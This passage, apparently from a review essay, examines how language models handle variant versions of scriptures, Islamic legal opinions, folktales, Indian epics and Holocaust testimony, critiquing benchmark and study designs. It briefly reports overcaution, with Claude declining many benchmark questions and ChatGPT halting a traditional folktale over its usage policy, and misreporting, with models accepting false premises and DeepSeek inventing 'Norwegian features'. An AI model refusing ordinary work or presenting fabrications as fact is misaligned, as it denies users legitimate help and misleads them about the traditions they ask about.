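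A larger set of 83 questions in IslamicLegalBench tests whether models can identify disagreements recorded in a legal text. Each question asks whether the author mentions another jurist's opinion on a subject and, if so, whose. No model answered more than 47 percent correctly. Elmahjub and colleagues observed that leading models often detected that other opinions existed but attributed them to the wrong scholars. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 27 percent of these questions when given worked examples, while the other models rarely declined.

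Models may also accept a wrong attribution from the user. In one question, Elmahjub and colleagues described a well-known Hanafi book as a major Maliki work and asked what made its methods typically Maliki. They tested models on 51 questions with false premises about schools, authors, dates or legal conditions. When the prompts included worked examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the premise 8 percent of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B 86 percent. Similarly, if a folklorist asked for a tale but named the wrong village, a model could supply a story to fit that label.

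### Bible apps and unmentioned alternatives

Christian churches have no agreed list of equally valid interpretations, so researchers have to decide which alternatives an answer should mention. Kurlberg, Schwáb and colleagues (2026) worked with the Bible Society, a British charity, on a pilot study, *AI, Bible Apps and Theological Bias*. They asked four Bible apps questions on which Christians disagree.

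According to Church Times' *Bible Society backs testing of chatbots on scripture* (2026), three of the six questions were about biblical theology and three asked for an explanation of particular verses. The researchers disguised their location so that the apps would respond as if to users in different countries. They graded the answers on criteria such as attention to the author's intention, application to life and the use of one biblical passage to interpret another.

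The answers leaned toward conservative evangelical theology. Rees Green, in *Chatbots have ‘evangelical’ bias, says Bible Society*, quotes the report as saying that the models "occasionally ignore alternative approaches without explanation or justification". Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* says the apps regularly present one approach as definitive, but the quotation from the report is the better guide to how often alternatives were missing. The Christian Today article also lists five chatbots, including ChatGPT, instead of four.

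Because the apps could answer freely, the pilot offers more direct evidence of omission than the multiple-choice questions in IslamicMMLU. But six questions are too few to estimate how common omission is. The study also can't show whether pretraining or preference tuning caused the evangelical leaning, because app makers add their own material. Rees Green reports, for example, that BibleGPT was trained on non-denominational evangelical Bible studies.

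In *Uncovering Theological and Ethical Biases in LLMs*, Elrod had five earlier general-purpose models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, write creative texts based on the Ten Commandments and the Book of Jonah. The texts leaned progressive. The difference from the Bible Society's result could come from the models, the apps' added material or the task. A creative retelling leaves more room to modernise a text than an explanation of a verse does.

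The Keller Center of The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, compared seven AI platforms on questions such as "Who is Jesus?" According to *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026), a presentation on the G20 Interfaith Forum's website, the researchers expected similar answers because the models share much of their technology and training data. Instead, two platforms nudged users toward Christianity, two nudged them away and three gave pluralist answers. Religion Unplugged's *Human Influence Can Shape AI Responses to Theological Questions* describes an "all sides" approach that included other faiths as well as Christianity. Such an answer may still give only one Christian view of Jesus. The benchmark also ranks platforms by theological accuracy, so a high rank does not indicate pluralism. The Chinese model DeepSeek ranked first.

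### When the wording itself varies

These tests concern what a law or passage means. Scriptures can also vary in their wording, as the Ramayana does, and a model might produce many interpretations of a scripture but only one version of its text. The two oldest complete manuscripts of Mark's Gospel end with the women fleeing the empty tomb. Most later manuscripts add twelve verses in which the risen Jesus appears. If a model's output includes only the longer ending, it omits a variant, even if it covers both Catholic and Protestant interpretations of the passage.

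Differences in wording can also lead to differences in practice. Muslims recognise several ways of reciting the Qur'an, known as readings, which sometimes differ by a single vowel. In verse 5:6, on washing before prayer, the word for "your feet" is *arjulakum* in some readings and *arjulikum* in others. *Arjulakum* groups the feet grammatically with the face and hands, which worshippers wash, while *arjulikum* groups them with the head, which they wipe. Jurists have argued over this verse for centuries, and Sunni and Twelver Shi'i Muslims follow different practices.

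In Arabic script, these two words differ only by a small mark above or below a letter. Abdelaal and colleagues removed such marks from the Qur'an and hadith texts in IslamicMMLU, a common step that makes Arabic text easier for software to match. Without the marks, the two readings look identical, so the benchmark cannot test whether a model knows both.

The questions about the number of verses in each chapter are also based on a single tradition, although early Muslim scholars in different cities divided the same text into verses differently. Abdelaal and colleagues use the common total of 6,236 verses, and in their sample question about the chapter al-Kahf they accept only 110. One of the answers they treat as wrong, 111, is the traditional count in Basra.

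The hadith questions exclude variants more directly. The same saying may appear in several collections with small differences in wording, and scholars may grade one version as more reliable than another. Abdelaal and colleagues made three changes to the material:

- They removed near-identical reports that different collections attribute differently.
- For questions about authenticity, they removed near-identical reports with different grades.
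- They cut the chain of narrators from every hadith, so that models could not identify a collection from the names.

Each change helps ensure that a question has one right answer or tests the intended knowledge. Together, the changes remove many of the cases where the collections disagree, along with the names of the people who passed down each version. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93 percent on the hadith questions, but this score does not measure whether the model knows that a saying exists in more than one form.

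One part of IslamicMMLU tests whether models can tell similar texts apart. The Qur'an repeats some phrases and stories in several chapters. Abdelaal and colleagues used 833 questions that ask which chapter a verse comes from. They chose only verses that closely resemble a verse in another chapter, and included the chapter with the most similar verse among the wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash got 99.4 percent right, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo got 40.3 percent.

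A researcher could adapt this method to the Gospels, which often describe the same event differently. In Mark, Jesus on the cross asks why God has forsaken him. In Luke, he commits his spirit to God, and in John he says, "It is finished." A multiple-choice question could test whether a model links each saying to the right Gospel, but only an open request for the story would show whether the model blends the accounts. Christians have long combined these sayings, as in Good Friday services on the seven last words of Jesus, although no single Gospel contains all seven.

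## Generated folktales and epics compared with recorded ones

In *"The Sweetheart in the Forest" and the Synthetic Storytellers*, Refsum (2025) used open-ended prompts to ask ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude for a folktale that has nine recorded Norwegian variants. Refsum could therefore compare the chatbots' versions with the tradition. Few studies make this comparison, because most research on generated stories concerns newly invented ones.

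### A murderous suitor in nine variants

The tale belongs to ATU 955, *The Robber Bridegroom*. In all nine Norwegian variants, a young woman visits the splendid house of the man she is to marry, discovers that he is violent and hides. She sees him murder another woman and gets the victim's severed finger, which has a ring on it. She escapes and exposes him when he comes to her home.

Jørgen Moe collected the best-known variant from Karen Ancher Huss, a clergyman's daughter who had married a landless farm worker. His partner Peter Christen Asbjørnsen printed it in 1871 as "The Sweetheart in the Forest". The suitor scatters peas to mark the way to his house, but a day too early, and the girl arrives while he is out. A caged bird warns her to be bold, but not too bold. At a feast, she describes what she saw as if it were a dream, then produces the finger. The guests kill the suitor and burn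 down his house.

Other storytellers changed the suitor. In one variant the girl will marry only a man with a silver nose, and the robber arrives with one. In another the suitor belongs to the underground people of Norwegian myth and vanishes when she exposes him. Two variants present the murders as local history, and one gives the killer's name and the location of his house.

### Three details that point to the Grimms

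Refsum collected 32 tales between 10 and 22 September 2025, using Norwegian prompts that asked either for the tale by its title or for "a Norwegian version of the folktale type ATU 955". The tales that followed ATU 955 closely resembled the Grimms' version, and three features distinguish them from the Norwegian variants.

| Feature | Nine Norwegian variants | Grimms' final edition (1857) | Chatbots' tellings of ATU 955 |
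|---|---|---|---|
| Suitor's house | Grand in all nine | Dark and sinister | Gloomy or run-down, with two exceptions |
| Girl's feelings | In most, nobody objects to the match | She dreads him from the start | She is uneasy from the start |
| Cannibalism | Two variants refer to it | The robbers eat their victims | Present in most |

The grand house in the Norwegian tale makes the suitor look like a good match. It also makes the bird's warning more frightening, because the girl can see nothing wrong, whereas a gloomy house would give the danger away. The house is also grand in the Danish variant that Ashliman (2001) translates in *The Robber Bridegroom*, where it looks like a small castle and has a magnificent living room.

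The girl's unease has a similar effect. In one of Claude's tellings, she notices something cold in the suitor's eyes. Norwegian storytellers usually left such feelings unstated, and Refsum argues that their listeners knew enough similar tales to sense the danger for themselves.

Comparing the Grimms' editions helps identify the chatbots' source. In the first edition, of 1812, the bride reaches "a large house", and she puts off her visit as though secretly afraid. In the 1857 edition, the house is sinister and she feels horror whenever she thinks of her bridegroom. The chatbots' tellings match the 1857 text or retellings based on it. In one telling by Claude, the robbers sprinkle salt on the dead woman's flesh, a detail found in the 1857 text but not the 1812 one. Folklorists use small details like this to trace oral tales to a printed book, as in Marzolph's work on the Grimms' influence.

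Cannibalism is more complicated because it does occur in the Norwegian tradition. In two of the nine variants, the victim can save her life by eating from a man's severed head and drinking blood, but she can't bring herself to do it. Refsum reads the violence in the Norwegian tradition as mainly sexual. The murderer tears off the woman's clothes, and the bird's advice to be bold but not too bold fits a society in which young men courted young women by visiting them in bed at night, fully dressed. Only one passage in the chatbots' tales mentions women without their clothes.

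Copying the Grimms does not explain this last change, because in the 1857 text the robbers also rip off their victim's clothes. The chatbots kept the cannibalism from that scene but mostly left out the undressing. Retellings for children or training against sexual content could be responsible. ChatGPT stopped partway through one telling that closely resembled the Norwegian one and cited its usage policy. This is only one case, but it suggests that a variant can disappear because of its content, however common it is in the training text.

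These tellings are the clearest evidence so far of a model defaulting to the dominant version of a traditional tale. They also fail the standard of steerable pluralism, since the prompt asked for a Norwegian version. The Norwegian variant was available in English translation on Ashliman's website, where it describes "a big grand house". Refsum suggests, plausibly, that the Grimms' version is more common in the training data because of its place in English-language education, but nobody has counted how often each version appears there.

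Some answers also made false claims about the tradition. DeepSeek listed "Norwegian features" of one of its tales, such as cured meat, a barn and a sawhorse, and said the tale's mild punishments suited a Norwegian context, but in Huss's variant the punishment is death and fire. Refsum calls such explanations complete fabrications. They may mislead readers more than leaving out other variants would, because they present the chatbot's version as typical of Norway. Refsum doesn't report how many answers mentioned that other variants exist.

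### When the title leads to another story

Asking for the tale by title failed in a different way, because most answers were inventions in the style of a folktale, though a few resembled ATU 955. If models always fell back on the dominant version, these prompts should have produced the Grimms' robbers too.

The title may have been a poor cue. "The Sweetheart in the Forest" suggests a romance, and a model that does not connect the title with the tale's plot can still write a story that fits the title. Several answers borrowed from ATU 425, *The Animal as Bridegroom*, whose Norwegian variants include the much better-known "East of the Sun and West of the Moon". In these answers a girl falls in love with a bear, or her lover vanishes and she sets out to find him.

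The user receives a new story under the title of an old one, rather than a version of ATU 955 produced by dominant-version choice, blending, omission or smoothing. The models may still have learned the Norwegian tale, since Calderon and colleagues found that models often store facts they can't recall when asked directly.

The inventions also show why variety alone is a poor measure of faithfulness. Refsum describes the answers to the title prompt as diverse, so they would score well on a test that counted only differences between answers, yet they would cover very few of the nine recorded variants.

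### Motifs and images out of place

Refsum calls motifs that appear outside their usual tale "floating". Several tellings of ATU 955 included motifs from *Bluebeard* (ATU 312), another story about a man who murders women. This is blending, but human storytellers and collectors also connected the two tales. In 1913 the folklorist Rikard Berge titled one of the nine Norwegian variants "Bluebeard". Honko's "pool of tradition" also allows narrative elements to combine in new ways. A motif from *Bluebeard* is therefore not an error in itself, and a researcher would have to check whether any recorded variant contains the same combination.

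Other details are harder to find in any tradition. In one of Gemini's tales, the girl holds up her hand to show the guests her engagement ring and finds a bloody ring of flesh there instead. In one of ChatGPT's, the wind in the forest smells of rotten meat. Neither tale mentions cannibalism, but Refsum suggests that the flesh and the smell are remnants of the cannibalism motif in the Grimms' version.

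The role of birds changed in the same way. Only two tellings, both by Gemini, kept the bird that warns the girl. In others, dead birds hang from the suitor's ceiling, ravens follow him, or a flock of birds helps the heroine, much as in Disney's *Cinderella*. A checklist that covered only whether a tale contains a bird would miss this change.

The ring of flesh is good evidence of blending. Its origin is less certain, because horror stories also contain flesh and blood, and Refsum could not inspect the models' training text. Peter Maber, who reviewed a draft for the journal, praised the interpretations but noted "quite a lot of speculation" (*Review Reports*, 2025).

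Many of the tales also show smoothing. Half of the 32 end happily ever after. Some reach that ending after a series of murders by adding a sentence in which the girl marries a kind and honest man. Claude closed one tale with the moral that people should trust their intuition and not be fooled by beautiful appearances. That moral fits the Norwegian tale better than Claude's versions, which are usually set in a gloomy house.

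Refsum calls the study preliminary, and its findings are more reliable as descriptions of particular tales than as estimates of how often features occur. Refsum doesn't state how many of the 32 tales came from each prompt, and one researcher judged them all. Refsum used the chatbots' public websites without logging in, so the exact models are unknown, and developers have released several generations of models since. A larger study might identify the motifs automatically, as *Large language models for folktale type automation based on motifs* (2025) did with variants of *Cinderella*.

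### Do three Indian traditions become one?

Refsum compared variants of a single tale. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, instead asked whether models confuse whole traditions, and chose three that differ greatly:

- The Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, which priests sing in front of a painted scroll. It tells of a hero who protects cattle in the desert.
- Sangam poetry, a body of classical Tamil poems about love and war from around 300 BCE to 300 CE.
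- Bengali folktales from an English collection that Lal Behari Day published in 1883.

Rathore gathered English versions of 11, 21 and 10 passages from these traditions. Claude Sonnet and Gemini each answered nine prompts three times, producing 54 outputs of roughly 150 to 200 words. For each tradition, one prompt only named it, another added details such as a hero's vow, and the third was in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali.

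Rathore embedded every text, averaged the vectors of each tradition's recorded passages, and measured each output's cosine similarity to the three averages. The first column of figures below gives the output's similarity to its own tradition, and the second gives its mean similarity to the other two. The last two columns combine both models and give only the similarity to the output's own tradition.

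| Tradition | Claude: own, others | Gemini: own, others | English prompts: own | Regional-language prompts: own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pabuji epic | 0.63, 0.53 | 0.66, 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Sangam poetry | 0.60, 0.41 | 0.56, 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Bengali folktales | 0.55, 0.44 | 0.60, 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

In all six combinations of model and tradition, the outputs were closer to their own tradition than to the others, so the models had not reduced the three traditions to one interchangeable Indian story. But names could explain part of this result. The English prompts for the epic included words such as "Pabuji" and "Marwar", which also appear in the recorded passages, so an output could score well by repeating them. Rathore raises this possibility and notes that the more detailed prompt produced lower similarity for the epic than the simple one (0.71 against 0.75).

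Rathore also averaged each model's outputs for each tradition and compared the averages. Their similarity ranged from 0.52 to 0.66. Rathore interprets this as partial homogenisation, because texts from such different traditions should be less similar.

This conclusion depends on how similar the recorded traditions are to one another on the same scale, which Rathore does not report. If the recorded passages also scored about 0.6, the models would not have made the traditions more alike. Rathore argues that the recorded traditions are well separated on a two-dimensional map of the vectors, but the generated texts also form separate clusters there, each near its own tradition.

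Averaging raises the figures too, because it cancels out much of what is peculiar to individual texts. Suppose a model writes nine stories for each of two traditions, and the similarity between two stories averages 0.5 within a tradition and 0.35 across traditions. The squared length of each average vector is then (1 + 8 × 0.5)/9, or 0.56, and the similarity between the two averages is 0.35/0.56, or about 0.63. A figure in Rathore's range can therefore come from individual stories that are much less alike.

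A shared machine style could have the same effect. The same two models wrote all the outputs, at similar lengths, whereas the recorded passages came from different translators and periods. An embedding can reflect similarities in length and style even when the plots differ. Comparing each model's Indian stories with its stories from elsewhere would show how much of the similarity comes from the model's usual style.

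Rathore had nine outputs for each model and tradition and did not test statistical significance. The study provides evidence that the models distinguish the three traditions, but only weak evidence that they make them more alike. It doesn't demonstrate any of the four outcomes, because Rathore did not check whether each output retold a recorded episode, combined several or invented a new one.

### Prompts in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali

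Prompting in a regional language lowered similarity to the recorded tradition in all three cases, by 0.11 for Tamil, 0.26 for the Pabuji epic and 0.27 for Bengali. Rathore suggests that a little-documented tradition such as the Pabuji epic makes up only a tiny part of the Hindi text that models learn from.

The measurement may explain much of the drop. Rathore compared the outputs with English translations, using an embedding model trained mainly on English. A faithful Bengali telling could score poorly because the embedding model does not place Bengali and English texts with the same meaning close together. Rathore acknowledges that this probably exaggerates the effect.

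Translating the English outputs into the three languages and measuring them again would be a simple check. If their scores fell by similar amounts, the embedding model alone could explain the result. For each language, Rathore reports only the outputs' similarity to their own tradition, but their similarity to the other two would also help identify the cause. If the regional-language outputs became less similar to all three traditions, that would suggest a problem with the measurement. A fall only for their own tradition would suggest that the model had lost something specific to that tradition.

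The problem also affects the comparison between traditions, because a third of the outputs in each average came from regional-language prompts. If the embedding model places texts in unfamiliar scripts close together, the traditions would look more alike than they are.

Even so, some loss in regional languages is plausible. On FiqhQA, a test that did not depend on embeddings, GPT-4o gave fewer fully correct legal rulings in Arabic than in English. Rathore's figures can't show whether a similar loss occurs with these epics, poems and tales, and they don't justify advising people to ask in English.

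### One plot for 236 nationalities

The best-known evidence of convergence comes from stories that models invent. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 nationalities, 11,800 in total. They report that most share one plot, in which the main character lives in or returns to a small town, finds the community losing touch with its past, and puts things right by reviving a tradition or organising an event.

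The stories added national details to this plot without changing it much. Of the 50 Norwegian stories, 20 were titled "The Whispering Pines", and a typical one featured a girl who met a guardian spirit in the forest. The American stories had no spirits, but 23 of their titles began with "The Last Train". Palestinian and Israeli stories both relied heavily on olive trees. Soldiers appeared in some of the Palestinian stories, but words such as "gun" and "kill" did not, and characters tended to respond to violence with festivals, murals and storytelling.

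Rettberg and Wigers contrast the model's Norwegian stories with the folktales about Askeladden, the Ash Lad, who leaves home, outwits his opponents, and wins a princess and half a kingdom. He never goes back to revive his village. However, the prompt asked for a "potential" Norwegian story, not an Askeladden tale. Rettberg and Wigers added "potential" to steer the model away from retelling, because without that word it often summarised existing novels. Modern Norwegian short stories would make a fairer comparison.

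A shared plot also does not necessarily mean that a collection lacks variety. The Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp analysed about 100 folktales and described their plots with 31 recurring events, such as a departure, a struggle and a return, that follow a fixed order. By that standard, traditional tales are also highly uniform. Much of the difference between variants lies in details that a plot summary leaves out, such as a silver nose or a splendid house. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adapts Propp's list to Chinese web fiction and also reports that models follow rigid plots, but it too examines new stories.

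Rettberg and Wigers read only some of the 11,800 stories. They relied on word counts, a close reading of the stories for four nationalities, and samples from many others, in which the same material recurred after about ten stories. They tested one small model with one prompt, and no human authors wrote stories for comparison. Their results strongly suggest that this model had a default plot. The mild treatment of conflict resembles smoothing, but the model had no earlier version from which to remove conflict.

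### Cultural facts that models know but do not use

A model might write generic stories because it knows little about the place. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation in India. Six models wrote 540 stories in English and 13 Indian languages about markets, family customs, local heroes and similar subjects. Each of 108 annotators, recruited from 71 places, read five stories about a place they knew well. They marked at least one misrepresentation in 88 percent of the stories and an average of 5.4 per story.

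The 88 percent figure from Bhagat and colleagues covers seven kinds of problem, including faulty logic, bad grammar and misspellings as well as cultural inaccuracies. Linguistic errors were the most common kind in the Indian languages, while cultural inaccuracies were the most common in English, at 0.8 per story. Only one annotator read each story. The study included no stories by human authors, so it is unclear how many faults the same annotators would find in ordinary fiction.

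Oversimplification is the category closest to a loss of variants. While developing their categories, Bhagat and colleagues showed people stories by GPT-4. In a story about a wedding in Kolkata, the model used "rangoli", a term common across India, for a decoration that Bengalis call *alpana*. In another, it described the music from a temple in Kerala as Carnatic, the classical music of southern India, but a local reader expected the temple style called *sopanam*. In both cases a widely known form replaced a local one. This resembles choosing the dominant version of a tale, though it affects a detail of a new story rather than a recorded tale.

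The researchers turned the marked passages into 1,683 questions to find out whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. One question was about where in Manipur a particular statue stands, because a story had put it in the wrong place. On average, the models answered 77 percent correctly in English and 60 percent in the Indian languages. They did about as well on questions based on their own mistakes. In English, for example, Llama 3.3 answered 87 percent of those correctly.

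These scores make it unlikely that missing knowledge explains most of the errors in English. However, 43 percent of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, so models could have guessed some answers correctly, and a question about a statue directs a model to a fact that it might not use while writing. Missing knowledge could explain more of the errors in the Indian languages, where Aya, a model built for many languages and cultures, correctly answered only 37 percent of the questions based on its own mistakes.

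This suggests that a test of factual knowledge may overestimate how well a model will tell a folktale. A chatbot might answer correctly that the house in the Norwegian variants is grand but still describe a gloomy one when it tells the tale. Refsum did not ask the chatbots such questions, so this remains a guess.

Avoiding local detail also reduces the number of errors, so a ranking based only on errors can favor vaguer stories. Llama 3.3 had the fewest misrepresentations per story (3.5) but also the fewest culturally specific terms (46). Gemini 2.5 Pro had 3.9 misrepresentations and 87 culturally specific terms.

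### Stories by people and by models

People repeat themselves too, so generated stories should be compared with human ones when measuring convergence. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) used 44 prompts from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, with two human stories for each. Ten models also wrote two stories for every prompt.

The comparison used sets of three stories written for the same prompt. One story was the reference, and annotators chose which of the other two was closer to it in theme, events and outcome. The instructions were to ignore style, names and setting, which reduces the problem of a shared machine style in Rathore's measurements. Two people judged each of 100 sets and agreed on 86 percent. When the reference was by one model and the other two stories were by a human and a different model, they chose the other model's story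 91 percent of the time.

To compare all 53,240 sets, Thennal and Hatzel used GPT-5 to extract each story's theme, events and outcome, then compared the embeddings of these summaries. This method matched the human judgements 82 percent of the time. By this measure, when a human story was the reference, the other human story was closer than a model's story only 31 percent of the time. For most models outside the small OLMo series, when the model's story was the reference, its own second story was closer 80 to 90 percent of the time. The lowest figure within the OLMo series was 63 percent, for the checkpoint before preference tuning.

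This is stronger evidence of convergence than a collection of similar plots, because people and models responded to the same prompts. But part of the gap arises because the human stories came from many authors, while each model was a single source. The result shows what readers would lose if one chatbot replaced many writers, but not whether a model repeats itself more than an individual writer does.

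The comparison also covers only new stories. Writers on Reddit have reason to be original, whereas people who tell ATU 955 mean to tell a tale their listeners may already know. The nine Norwegian variants share most of their plot and would probably look very similar on this measure, so a low human score could not serve as the standard for a folktale. The instruction to ignore setting would also hide one of Refsum's clearest findings, because whether the house was grand or gloomy would not affect the result.

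## Summaries of oral history testimony

A model summarising testimony works from transcripts the user supplies, so if a detail is in the transcripts but not in the summary, the model lost it while condensing them. By contrast, a chatbot that gets a Norwegian folktale wrong may never have learned the Norwegian version. Closed-book tests of competing accounts also can't show as precisely where a detail was lost.

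Training can still influence which details end up in a summary. A summary can omit a detail from one person's story or a disagreement between two stories.

### One episode, told in 1979 and 1997

Even one person's testimony can exist in variants. In *Story alteration in oral history retellings*, Mlynář, Kocián and colleagues (2025) compared interviews with Eva B., a Holocaust survivor born in Berlin in 1924. She spoke to Yale's Fortunoff Video Archive for 44 minutes in 1979 and to the Shoah Foundation's Visual History Archive for three hours in 1997.

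In both interviews she described 15 March 1939, when the German army marched into Bohemia and Moravia. She went to the post office in the sleet and saw a German soldier take over directing traffic from a Czech policeman. Both times she said, in almost the same words, that the policeman stood there and didn't know what to do, but other parts of the story changed.

| | 1979 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the interview | Three minutes in | After a 30-minute tape about her childhood |
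| Why she went out | No clear reason | Her mother sent her |
| What the scene illustrates | "The conflict of power" | Nobody knew the Germans were coming |

A third interview, in 2010, was the longest of the three at almost five hours, but she did not mention the policeman.

Mlynář and colleagues describe how the versions differ and deliberately avoid explaining why. They note that Shoah Foundation interviewers routinely asked about family in detail, so by 1997 her mother was already part of the story. They also write that in 1979 she didn't know why she went to the post office. In the transcript, however, "I don't know why" comes between her remark that she remembers the day vividly and her mention of the post office, so she may have meant that she didn't know why she remembered the day. The recording might show which she meant, but a model's interpretation based only on the transcript would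 be a guess.

When a narrator tells a story differently in two interviews, historians keep both versions because each is evidence of what happened and of how the narrator understood it at the time. Mlynář and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of two interviews with Anita Lasker-Wallfisch, who played in the women's orchestra at Auschwitz. She spoke of envy when discussing other survivors' criticism in 1998, and of alleged collaboration when discussing it in 2006. Someone who read only the later interview would miss the change.

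A summary of Eva B.'s interviews might blend her accounts by reporting that her mother sent her to the post office, where she saw an illustration of the conflict of power. She gave both details but never combined them. A summary based only on the 1997 version would avoid that error but omit her earlier interpretation.

### What ChatGPT left out

Jan Burzlaff, a historian at Cornell University, asked ChatGPT to summarise testimonies that Holocaust survivors had recorded in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut in 1995. Burzlaff used five testimonies, according to ScienceBlog's *Why ChatGPT Can’t Handle Holocaust Stories*, and published the results in a 2025 essay in the journal *Rethinking History*.

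In one testimony, Luisa D. describes fleeing into the Polish forests in 1942, when she was seven. Her mother cut her own finger with a stone and put the blood on Luisa's lips to relieve her thirst. ChatGPT's summary left this out. Burzlaff argues in the publisher's release, published by Scimex as *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, that this omission alone shows why human historians remain indispensable.

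Samuel W. recalled that he took 25 lashes in a concentration camp without groaning and that a German officer praised him for it. ScienceBlog reports that ChatGPT could handle the facts but missed the psychological complexity. Jacobo B. jumped between Kraków, the forests and the Austrian Alps as he spoke. ChatGPT sorted such accounts into orderly themes, and students in Burzlaff's course praised this as efficient.

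Burzlaff concludes that AI systems "excel at coherence but falter at contradiction". The cases support the claim about coherence better than the claim about contradiction. Samuel W.'s story contains a painful tension, but he does not contradict himself or another witness. To show that ChatGPT handles contradiction badly, Burzlaff would have to give it conflicting accounts and check whether both remain in its summary.

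Selected cases like those in Burzlaff's essay can show that a failure happens and what is lost when it does. The omission in Luisa D.'s case is easy to verify, whereas readers may disagree about whether a summary captures psychological complexity. But Burzlaff chose the testimonies and the details, so the cases can't show how often ChatGPT makes such omissions. Neither ScienceBlog nor Scimex gives the prompt, the model version or the length of the summaries. The length matters because leaving out the mother's blood is a more serious fault in 1,000 words than in 50.

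Burzlaff also predicts that a system that fails on extreme suffering will distort subtler histories too. This does not necessarily follow, because a chatbot trained to avoid graphic violence might omit violent details but still summarise an account of a strike or a migration well.

Language models have done better at sorting testimony. In *Large Language Models for Oral History Understanding*, Cherukuri, Moses and colleagues (2025) had models sort sentences from interviews about the incarceration of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. On 558 sentences from 15 narrators, ChatGPT's labels for six subjects, such as military service, had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and wrong labels) of 88.7 percent. This fits the students' praise for ChatGPT's themes. However, sorting doesn't require a model to discard most of the sentences, as summarizing does. Cherukuri and colleagues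 also removed the interviewers' questions, which can influence what a narrator includes and may have done so in Eva B.'s case.

### Losses before and after the summary

An AI tool that reads only the transcript of a testimony can miss what the video conveys. *The gap between facts and understanding* (Burzlaff, 2026) describes a seminar in which students watch a survivor's video testimony before giving the transcript to an AI tool. In one case, the tool interpreted a survivor's reunion with her brother in Auschwitz as a comfort. The student who had watched the video knew that the survivor had seen her brother being led to the gas chambers.

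If the transcript made this clear, the tool misinterpreted it, but if only the survivor's voice and gestures did, a person reading the transcript could have made the same mistake. To tell which happened, Burzlaff would need a group of students who only read the transcript. Burzlaff also designed the course so that students would run into such failures, so it is a poor guide to how often they occur. The tools also had successes, such as detecting that a survivor repeated "no question about it" at moments of intense recall, a habit that a listener might sense without being able to name.

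Other systems turn testimony into pictures, and more can be lost in that step. *What Gets Lost When Memory Becomes Media?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) used 82 oral history interviews from diaspora communities to produce sequences of six images, so it does not directly measure what text summaries omit.

One study compared two pipelines. The first used several AI agents to divide an interview into scenes, and the second worked from a single summary. The researchers derived criteria for success from oral history theory and designed 15 metrics around three kinds of failure. In most cases, planning the scenes well conflicted with preserving the narrative. The strength of the testimony's narrative structure was the main predictor of this conflict, and the researchers propose using it to choose a pipeline for each interview.

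The conflict is plausible because a picture has to show a definite place and moment, while a speaker can move between several or leave them vague. An illustrator could easily draw the soldier and the policeman in Eva B.'s story, but would struggle to show that Eva B. took different lessons from the scene in 1979 and 1997.

### When the sources disagree

*AutoJourn* (2026), a paper on automated journalism, notes that no established benchmark tests whether summaries preserve opposing positions. The closest controlled tests use encyclopedia articles, film reviews and political opinions instead of testimony.

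*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) studied the Night Attack of 1462, a battle between the forces of Vlad the Impaler and the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. The researchers extracted conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles, such as that the attack was a victory and that it was a failed assassination. A language model then summarised the claims under four prompts, and a separate language model instance scored the summaries from 0 to 1.

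| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Say what each source claims and do not resolve the dispute | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the plain request, the model often gave only one side's version. Creanga and colleagues recommend the last prompt, but the historian prompt, which doesn't mention disagreement, preserved the conflict equally well. The model could evidently report both sides, so its failure under the plain request came from its default behaviour rather than a lack of ability. A different prompt might also have changed Burzlaff's results.

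These scores come from a single event, and the task was easier than summarising raw transcripts because the researchers had already extracted the conflicting claims. The last prompt also asked for exactly what the scoring rewarded. Language models also score summaries unreliably. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), the correlation between their scores and human ratings never exceeded 0.4.

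Creanga and colleagues consider a summary neutral if it represents the conflict accurately and attributes each claim, not if it finds a middle position. If one source reports 15,000 casualties and another reports 1,500, the average, 8,250, appears in neither source. They also warn against giving a baseless claim equal standing.

A summary can preserve a disagreement only if its sources contain it. In another part of the study, the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the Battle of Posada (1330) had only 2 of 119 citations in common. A faithful summary of one article would still leave out much of what the others rely on.

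Models also differ greatly in how well they preserve disagreements. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' summaries of sets of film reviews. GPT-4.1 rated each summary from 1 to 10 for how clearly it showed where critics disagreed. GPT-5 averaged 6.66, and Llama 3.2 3B averaged 1.18. Size was not the only factor, since Qwen3-4B averaged 6.68 and the larger Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 3.25.

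Aghaebe and colleagues also compared the summaries with ones written by staff at the review site Rotten Tomatoes. GPT-5's summaries scored 0.84 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, and Llama 3.2 3B's scored 0.83. A summary can therefore closely resemble a human one while hiding the disagreement. They did not score the staff's summaries for disagreement, so the study can't show whether people preserve it better.

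Their proposed remedy first calculates the overall verdict that conflicts least with the individual reviews, then has a model put it into words. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's score to 6.42 but lowered GPT-5's to 5.13. The remedy could be harmful for testimony. If three witnesses say that a guard fired and two say that he did not, and the method simply adds up the conflicts, it will choose the verdict that he fired. The calculation could then drop the other account before the model writes the summary.

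Summaries of larger collections can also lose minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten public questions and found that summaries by 18 models systematically underrepresented minority positions. The study tested policy opinions rather than memories, but an unusual testimony in a large archive could be left out of a summary in the same way.

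### Every summary leaves something out

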